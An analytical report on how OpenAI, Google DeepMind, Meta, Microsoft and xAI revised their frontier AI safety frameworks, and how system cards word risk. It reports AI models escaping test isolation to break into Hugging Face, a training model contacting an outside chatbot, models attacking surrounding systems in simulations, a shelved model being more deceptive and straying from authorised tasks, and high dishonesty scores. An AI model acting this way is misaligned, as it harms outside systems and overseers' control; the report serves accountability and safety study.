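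Adler was right about the disclosure. The change log has twelve entries, including one in which OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's full ability, but none covers the narrowing of the fine-tuning commitment. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, and he thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it without following it. But he wanted OpenAI to say clearly that it had backed away from this one.

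### Outside testers

In the beta, OpenAI promised that qualified independent parties would audit its test results, at intervals set by its own advisory group or leadership. It also promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to models for testing. In Version 2, OpenAI instead promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it decides that a release "warrants deeper testing". It sets similar conditions on having outsiders stress-test its safeguards, and its advisory group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinions.

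OpenAI still uses the word "will" in its promises about testing, but it decides whether a release needs outside testers and whether using them is feasible. There were practical reasons for caution in 2025, when few organisations could test for dangerous biological skills and models were coming out more often. Even so, when OpenAI releases a model without outside tests, readers can no longer tell from that alone whether it broke a promise.

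### The clause about rivals

In version 2, OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards because of what a competitor does. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the level of danger in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. It "could adjust" its requirements in that field, but only under these conditions:

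- It has "rigorously" confirmed that the release happened.
- It judges that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions make the clause stricter than many summaries of it suggest. A competitor's launch alone is not enough to invoke it, and OpenAI would break its commitment by using it in secret. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets no comparable minimum for cases where a close competitor has weak protections. But a promise to be more protective than a careless rival may require very little, so the clause's strictness depends mostly on the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

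When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any ordinary release, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that competitors have already released. The requirement for public acknowledgement does not apply to this decision. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a release without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

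OpenAI did not cite the clause in any of its three main posts on Astra in August and September 2026, although it could easily have had a competitive reason to.

### "Safely" in the mission statement

OpenAI also shortened its mission statement, the broadest claim it makes. In its US tax filing for 2023, it gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, which it submitted in November 2025, the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The removal of "safely" attracted wide attention in February 2026. The new wording also omits the phrase about financial return. OpenAI submitted the filing shortly after completing a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares.

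The new sentence closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI had already used it to open version 2 of the framework in April 2025, immediately before a commitment to "safely developing and deploying" its systems. In August 2026 the company still described alignment research as "central to our mission". OpenAI may have made the edit only to use the same sentence everywhere. Neither version specifies a harm or a test, so removing the word took away an assurance but didn't change OpenAI's specific duties.

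### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High cyber capability, a step it described as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the protections against misalignment that its framework required for such a model. The group also alleged a breach of California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

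OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It read the framework as requiring the protections only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, who had read the same documents, did not find them ambiguous.

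The disputed passage is one row in a table. For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column includes the line "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by "for large-scale internal deployment". That line does not mention autonomy. In the adjacent column on risks, OpenAI writes that models able to bypass its sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to manage every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

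This layout gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard responds to a risk in the neighbouring column. If the model cannot act for long on its own, that risk does not arise, so the safeguard has nothing to prevent.

The rest of the document supports the critics' reading. Where OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it put the limit in the same line, as with "for large-scale internal deployment". It could have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" in the same way. An appendix is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists several arguments OpenAI can use to show that its protections against misalignment are sufficient, and one is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", supported by tests of long-range autonomy. A lack of autonomy is therefore a way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI would still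 have to make the argument and present the evidence to its advisory group.

Another passage is ambiguous. In the table of Research Categories, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked field, which seems to settle the matter against OpenAI. But the column is headed "Potential response", so the entry could describe what OpenAI would do once a model had shown long-range autonomy.

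OpenAI's reading also creates a practical problem because it would make a mandatory safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, an ability for which the framework sets no threshold. In the same version, OpenAI had moved long-range autonomy to the Research Categories, partly because its account of the danger was not yet mature enough to set one. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be certain its model lacked this ability, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led comparisons of how long AI systems can work alone.

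The critics' reading is better, but the text is unclear enough that OpenAI could have held its own view in good faith. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI may not have broken the law, because the requirement concerns large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI said at launch that its programmers had used early versions to debug the model's own training, which suggests serious internal use but does not show how widely staff used the model.

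OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling is publicly known. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, five months after the dispute, OpenAI's models got past the controls that should have isolated them during an internal test of hacking skills. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disputed safeguards were meant to prevent this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards to test their full abilities, and that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. A research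 model that OpenAI did not plan to release, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. This shows the danger of applying protections against an ability only after the developer recognises it. It does not show whether GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had long-range autonomy in February.

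### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra was not involved in the break-in. Its case arose from test results that came in during the first week of August, while OpenAI was still dealing with the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI wrote | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra has Critical cyber capability | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
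| 18 August | "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework" | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Prepared a release with limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities |

In version 2, a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its preliminary conclusion only the night before. It acted on the possibility without waiting for proof. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*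 (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

By 1 September the evidence was stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra found two unknown flaws while taking it. In trials run by experts, Astra escaped a browser's protections and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

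Version 2 of OpenAI's framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI slowed work on Astra without ever stopping all of it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) nevertheless described the slower development as something the framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that some training and evaluations already met the company's new security requirements, while "a significant number" of other tasks remained paused.

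OpenAI can reasonably argue that the halt could end before it had formally classified Astra. The duty to halt applies only until the company has "specified" safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model, and by 18 August it had described stricter requirements for Astra. But version 2 gives examples of safeguards for High models and none for Critical ones. OpenAI therefore set the standard for ending the halt when it already needed one, and outsiders have nothing to check the new requirements against.

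In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote about the Critical level that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Astra reached that level before OpenAI made the update. OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had written only "expect", but the missing update should have explained what a Critical model requires.

The threshold still led OpenAI to announce an unfavourable finding about an unreleased product, pause work that did not meet the new security rules, and add monitoring. It is harder to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, and it held back the largest run while it raised its safety standards in response to both the incident and the finding. Without the incident, the finding might have had less effect.

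OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". In support, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, and refusals are only one of several layers of protection. But version 2 sets no numerical threshold for a sufficiently small risk, so the results could inform OpenAI's judgement but could not show that Astra had passed.

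### The rewrite that has not appeared

In its 18 August post, OpenAI said it was seeking a rewrite because its models were becoming dangerous during training and it wanted an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Version 2 focuses on the decision to release a model, although it also requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed. The Hugging Face incident, however, involved a model that was not about to be released.

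OpenAI followed this on 28 September with guidelines for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these documents would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to "codify these practices".

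"Should", "ideally" and "aspirational" express only a weak obligation in these statements. The Chinese journalist 卜淑情 used firmer wording in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reporting that developers "must" complete the documents before training, though the same article noted that OpenAI was still putting its recommendations into practice and expected to revise them.

The rules themselves are more demanding than the verbs used to state them. Someone outside the team responsible for a training run would write a dissenting report on the run's safety case, and the team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run, whereas the Safety Advisory Group cannot block anything under version 2. OpenAI would also publish the findings of investigations into serious misalignment. If the company writes these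 rules into its framework with firm verbs, they will be stronger than anything in either earlier version.

On the day OpenAI published the guidelines, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the story, Jain said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Version 2 treats alignment as one of several possible safeguards and sets no minimum score for it, so OpenAI was applying a standard that the public could not read. The decision was at least as strict as a written threshold would have required, but nobody outside the company could have predicted it or could tell whether the next model met the same standard. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

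In the meantime, on 20 September, a model in training had found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training again, and also evaluation, for its most capable models until 1 October, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. No published threshold required that pause either.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, gives the fullest account of the new approach. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standards. OpenAI also says it will investigate every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and disclose it where possible and appropriate. If staff disagree about disclosure, the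 Safety Advisory Group decides.

The post describes current practice, and OpenAI did not present it as version 3 of the framework. As of 10 November, more than three months after OpenAI announced the rewrite, the recent posts on its *Safety* news page did not include a new version. The company had published guidelines and explanations but apparently had not replaced the April 2025 text.

OpenAI's practice now goes further than version 2 of its framework, most clearly on outside testers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under agreed rules on publication and conflicts of interest. This is far more access than version 2 promises. But until OpenAI adds the arrangement to its framework, version 2 would allow it to end the assessments on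 the ground that outside testing was no longer "feasible".

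## What did Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI change?

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all rewritten their safety frameworks since February 2025. Zhu traced each commitment from one version to the next and counted how many each company had weakened, strengthened or added. The table leaves out one edit to xAI's first draft.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
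|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, first version to second (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI, draft to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Zhu weighs a longer gap between reviews the same as a dropped promise to hold back a model, so the counts show the direction of the changes better than their importance. Across all the companies, about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, which makes Google's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2 stand out.

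### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025 and version 3.0 that September.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Help with major cyberattacks | Cuts costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | "sufficient uplift" to add severe harm |
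| Safety case after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Who reviews | Bodies "such as" three named councils | "the appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors' models, in release decisions | Not mentioned | Added risk is "likely low" if similar models have few safeguards |

The first row is the capability threshold for AI that accelerates its own development. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) gave "2x" only as an example, but outsiders could use it with the dates as a rough test. They could estimate the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 and check whether it had since doubled. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes neither the number nor the dates.

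Google also deleted the word "can" from this threshold. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress this much, but version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" to do so. A model now reaches the threshold only after the acceleration that the threshold is meant to guard against, though Google still sets earlier "alert thresholds" to warn that a model is getting close.

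Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling. They did not mention the missing "2x". "Sharpened" is a fair description of one change. The threshold for full automation of research used to refer to "the AI R&D pipeline". It now refers to automating, at about the same cost, the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI capabilities, which Google can check against its own staff. For research acceleration and cyberattacks, though, the new definitions are vaguer than the old ones.

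In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google committed to keep updating a model's safety case by attacking its own safeguards and rethinking the likely threats. In version 3.0, Google updates the safety case if monitoring after release shows a need. This could sensibly avoid unnecessary work, since a safety case does not need rewriting when nothing has changed. But an outsider who finds an old safety case can no longer say that Google has broken a promise.

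Version 3.0 names no council. The earlier wording had introduced the councils with "such as", so they were already only examples, which makes removing their names a smaller change. Version 2.0 did contain one firm duty, however, which was that the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council "will periodically review" how the company carried out the framework.

Google argues that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere with few safeguards, one more well-protected model adds little danger. Version 2.0 applied a narrower form of this argument to security, allowing Google to relax its recommended security if its model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 requires only that the other models have weaker security. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment but, unlike Google, promises to acknowledge it publicly.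 *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that if several companies measure risk relative to one another, they could lower their standards together.

Google also removed a sentence saying that its response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". That sentence had committed Google to very little. Under version 3.0, when a model reaches a threshold, Google must still approve its safety case before releasing it to outside users, but not before developing it further.

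Google strengthened some of its commitments. It used to require an approved safety case before making a model generally available, and now requires one before any external release. For models that reach the research thresholds, it also requires one before large-scale use inside the company. Google also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

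### Deep Think and "meaningful new capabilities"

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for hard reasoning problems. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent.

Under version 3.0, Google assesses every new frontier model for severe risks when it first releases the model outside the company. It reassesses a later version only if that version "has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, the watchdog that had a few days earlier accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think.

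Gallagher gives the group's account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A Google spokesperson first told the group that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which showed the model "was safe to launch". A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. That is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the timing.

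The framework partly supports Google's first reply, since it lets the company skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". A model can get better at abstract puzzles without learning anything about growing viruses. But Google lists reasoning among the abilities it measures to detect a material increase in performance, and it is hard to see why a score that more than doubled on a reasoning test would not count.

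The second reply is the stronger defence. Version 3.0 requires Google to assess a changed model but not to publish the assessment. If the additional evaluations covered the risks in the framework, Google kept its commitment, but nobody outside the company could confirm it. If Gallagher is right about the new model, the disputed phrase would not matter, because a new frontier model needs an assessment regardless of how much it has improved.

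### Version 3.1

Google rewrote the disputed clause two months later. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a model needs a full assessment only if two conditions are met. The model must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google must believe that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. In version 3.0, the second condition was only Google's stated reason for the rule. The change lets Google release a much more capable version without a full assessment if it believes that its earlier justification still holds.

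The change log describes this edit only as "Included more detail on our risk management process". Google did add useful detail. It now says it may run lighter versions of its danger tests to help it decide, and a new glossary explains when two versions count as the same model. The glossary would have helped in the Deep Think dispute, but there is no evidence that the dispute prompted either change.

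Most of the other changes in version 3.1 made the framework stronger. Google added two "Tracked Capability Levels", lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that can understand their situation and avoid oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control.

In version 3.0, Google called its approach to that second danger "illustrative only" and said that monitoring of a model's written reasoning "may be applied". In version 3.1, Google says it "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of such models, including their riskier uses inside the company. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, additional safeguards "will be applied".

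Google also raised its recommended security for dangerous models from level 2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. A year earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its own security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders. In a smaller edit, Google strengthened the conditions for accepting a model's risk by changing "if, for example" in version 3.0 to "if" in version 3.1.

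Google also weakened a few commitments. It had promised that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", and now promises only to review it that often. It can also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. Google did not restore the "2x". An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but found the new section on governance thin. That section describes clearly allocated responsibilities but doesn't name anyone who holds them.

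### Meta's open retreat and its additions

Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026. The change log is unusually explicit about the most important weakening. For a model at the high risk threshold, Meta's stated response changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". At the critical threshold, it changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

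The new labels exaggerate the difference at the high threshold. Under the old framework, Meta was also to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", so the framework arguably never ruled out releasing the model once the safeguards worked. Under the new one, Meta will not release a high-risk model without "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Zhu counts the change as a weakening but flags it as mixed. The default stated in the table has still changed, from keeping the model inside the company to describing how it could be released.

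The new text is looser about the critical threshold in some places than in others. In the main table, Meta can continue development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Two pages later, it can continue only after it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not apply to models at the less dangerous high threshold.

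Meta made its thresholds easier to reach. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and it is now whether the model could "substantially contribute to" one. A model that was one of several possible sources of help might have stayed below the old threshold but would reach the new one. Meta therefore applies a more flexible response to a larger group of models.

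Meta was less open about an earlier edit. In February 2025, its original framework applied to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones available. By late March, Meta had replaced the file with one that covered only models that exceed them, but had left the version number at 1.1. Meta could then have released a model as capable as the best on the market without applying its framework. Under the new file, Meta would also hold back a model for contributing to "a threat scenario" rather than "a catastrophic outcome". Zhu found that several companies had replaced files in a similar way, but only Meta's replacement contained material changes.

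The 2026 change log has the same problem, because it gives the narrower March wording as the old definition. A reader relying on it would not learn that the framework had once covered models that merely matched the best. The new definition is broad again, covering any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and any likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the dangerous fields.

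In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called its new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". The 57 added commitments largely support that description. Meta will publish a preparedness report with each frontier model it releases, closed or open, covering its tests, safeguards and reasons for the release. It published the first report, for its Muse Spark model, with the framework. It will also publish a specification of how its models should behave and report how well they follow it.

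Meta's additions include loss of control as a third area of risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people responsible for decisions, and promises to protect employees who report that the company has not followed its framework. It also defines a phrase that Google left undefined, saying that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" if a model reaches the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication, in several fields and on at least two recent benchmarks in each.

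These commitments make Meta's conduct much easier to check. They require Meta to explain publicly why it thought a high-risk model was safe to release, but they do not replace the old default of keeping such a model inside the company.

### Microsoft's review period

In its first framework, Microsoft promised an explicit discussion "every six months" of how the document might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to "at least every twelve months". Microsoft explained in the change log that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but did not mention that the interval had doubled.

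The explanation is accurate, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows intervals of up to twelve months. But Microsoft could also have complied with the code by keeping its six-month promise. It can still hold the discussion more often, and a yearly review that leads to real changes would be more useful than two that don't. AI models can change a great deal in the additional six months, though, and outsiders can no longer expect a review within six months of the last one.

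### xAI and the MASK threshold

xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders. The company published a fuller framework on 20 August, about six months after the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. In the draft, it had promised to have outsiders attack its safeguards to test them. Zhu records this promise as weakened in the August version, because xAI changed who would do the testing. xAI has not published an explanation or a list of changes for any of its revisions.

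xAI's August framework set a numerical threshold, which most frameworks lack. xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a 71.9 per cent rate of lying on MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The argument has some logic, since MASK tests statements of fact and programmers mostly want working code. But programming models often act on a computer with little supervision, and one that misreports what it has done could do more damage there than in a conversation. Gallagher makes a similar point about loss of control.

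The wording supports the critics. In the December 2025 version, xAI's criterion for "system deployment" was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", and that sentence made no exception for coding models. xAI's next disputed score, 49 per cent for Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just inside the limit.

In the June 2026 version, xAI removed the number. It now decides whether each risk it has identified is acceptable by applying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with "a margin of security". There is a case for the change, since the old limit let a model pass while lying in almost half of its answers, and a single benchmark provides little information about most dangers. The new test covers every risk that xAI identifies. But anyone could check that a score of 71.9 exceeded the old limit of 50, while no published score can show that a model has failed the new test.

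Meta's 2026 framework includes its own MASK figure, a score of "at least 40%" for models that have reached certain levels of ability. If the score is the percentage of honest answers, as "at least" suggests, this is even more lenient than xAI's old limit. Meta calls the figure illustrative and subject to revision, so a lower score would not clearly break a commitment.

### How twelve frameworks scored

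*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the commitments in all twelve published frameworks as they stood in late 2025, before most of the 2026 revisions. It used 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice from any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

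| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because of the standard used. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI. Falling short of the peer ceiling is harder to excuse, because at least one competitor had already made each of the commitments it includes. The gap was widest in governance, where a company can adopt established practices without solving any scientific problem.

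This kind of score measures the text of a framework, so a company with careful habits but a short document would score badly. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present and did not judge how good it was. Scoring also required judgement, but they published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual scores.

Some later revisions address low-scoring areas. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and Meta has since named two responsible officers. However, its Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer, who also approves releases, so the role is not independent of the people who want to launch the model. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

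All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. xAI moved further away from measurable conditions in June 2026, when it replaced its MASK limit with a judgement about whether each risk is acceptable.

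## How do system cards and risk reports say how sure the developer is?

When a developer judges a risk acceptable without a number to compare it with, as xAI has done since June 2026, readers depend on how it words that judgement. A few phrases recur in system cards and risk reports, and some that sound alike commit the developer to very different things.

| Phrase | What the developer is asserting | What would prove it wrong |
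|---|---|---|
| "We rule out…" | The evidence is good enough to conclude that the model lacks the ability | Somebody gets the model to show the ability |
| "We cannot rule out…" | The evidence does not settle the question | Evidence already in hand that did settle it |
| "We found no evidence of…" | The developer looked and found nothing | A finding it already had |
| "As a precaution" | It is acting before it has decided the question | It did not take the action |
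| "Very low but not negligible" | The risk lies between two limits | Very little, unless it states the limits |

The phrase "we cannot rule out" gives no probability. A developer could honestly use it whether it thinks a model is 2 per cent or 70 per cent likely to have an ability.

The strength of a "no evidence" claim depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during tests of hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins to real systems on 30 July. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth break-in among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged,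 and found nothing else as serious. This is much stronger evidence than if the first scan had found nothing, but a system card could report both results in the same words.

### Unable to do harm, or prevented from doing it

A developer can call a model safe because it lacks a dangerous ability or because safeguards stop people from using that ability, and these two claims need different evidence.

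To show that a model lacks an ability, a developer has to remove its safeguards, try hard to draw the ability out, and fail. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. For much of the biological and chemical testing, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version without refusal training. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, which can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small.

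Specialists then rated how much the model had helped them, from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons, citing its weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The chemists' disagreement shows that such a finding can depend heavily on who does the testing.

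To show that safeguards work, the developer needs skilled people to attack the version it releases, and it has to check that the safeguards cover every route to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had that access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Sound tests of the filters' accuracy during those eleven months could still have missed the gap.

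Anthropic says it "may spend less time discussing" whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards required at that threshold are in place. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but it gives readers less evidence about the model's abilities just when they most need to know how much damage a failed safeguard could do.

### From ruling danger out to acting as a precaution

Until 2025, developers mostly justified a release by arguing that the model fell below their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But in May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having decided that the model required them, because it could no longer clearly rule out such capabilities in biological and chemical weapons as it had for earlier models.

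In June 2025, OpenAI outlined its preparations for models with High biological capability. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached that level. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google similarly reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early alert threshold for biological weapons, but did not conclude that it had reached the full capability threshold. A year later, OpenAI used similar reasoning to restrict work on Astra.

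The argument for this approach is that unnecessary filters annoy some biologists, whereas missing filters could contribute to a catastrophe. The disadvantage is that a developer may never have to answer the original question. Sixteen months after Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was still writing that it had "conservatively treated" its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, an ability it calls CB-1.

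The wording also varies within Anthropic's September card. In the summary, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", with some uncertainty. In the chapter on risk, it says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold. After the test results, it concludes that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold. The safeguards are the same in each case, so the difference did not affect the release. But people who accurately quote different sections of the card could report different degrees of certainty.

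Anthropic does not treat every uncertain result this way. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to distrust the test, but the summary mentions no precaution in response. An outsider cannot easily predict whether Anthropic will respond to doubt with new safeguards or only note it.

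### The adjectives in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports also began as a precaution. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was already hard to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic promised then to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Sabotage risk is its term for the risk that a model's own actions, not directed by a human, contribute to a later catastrophe.

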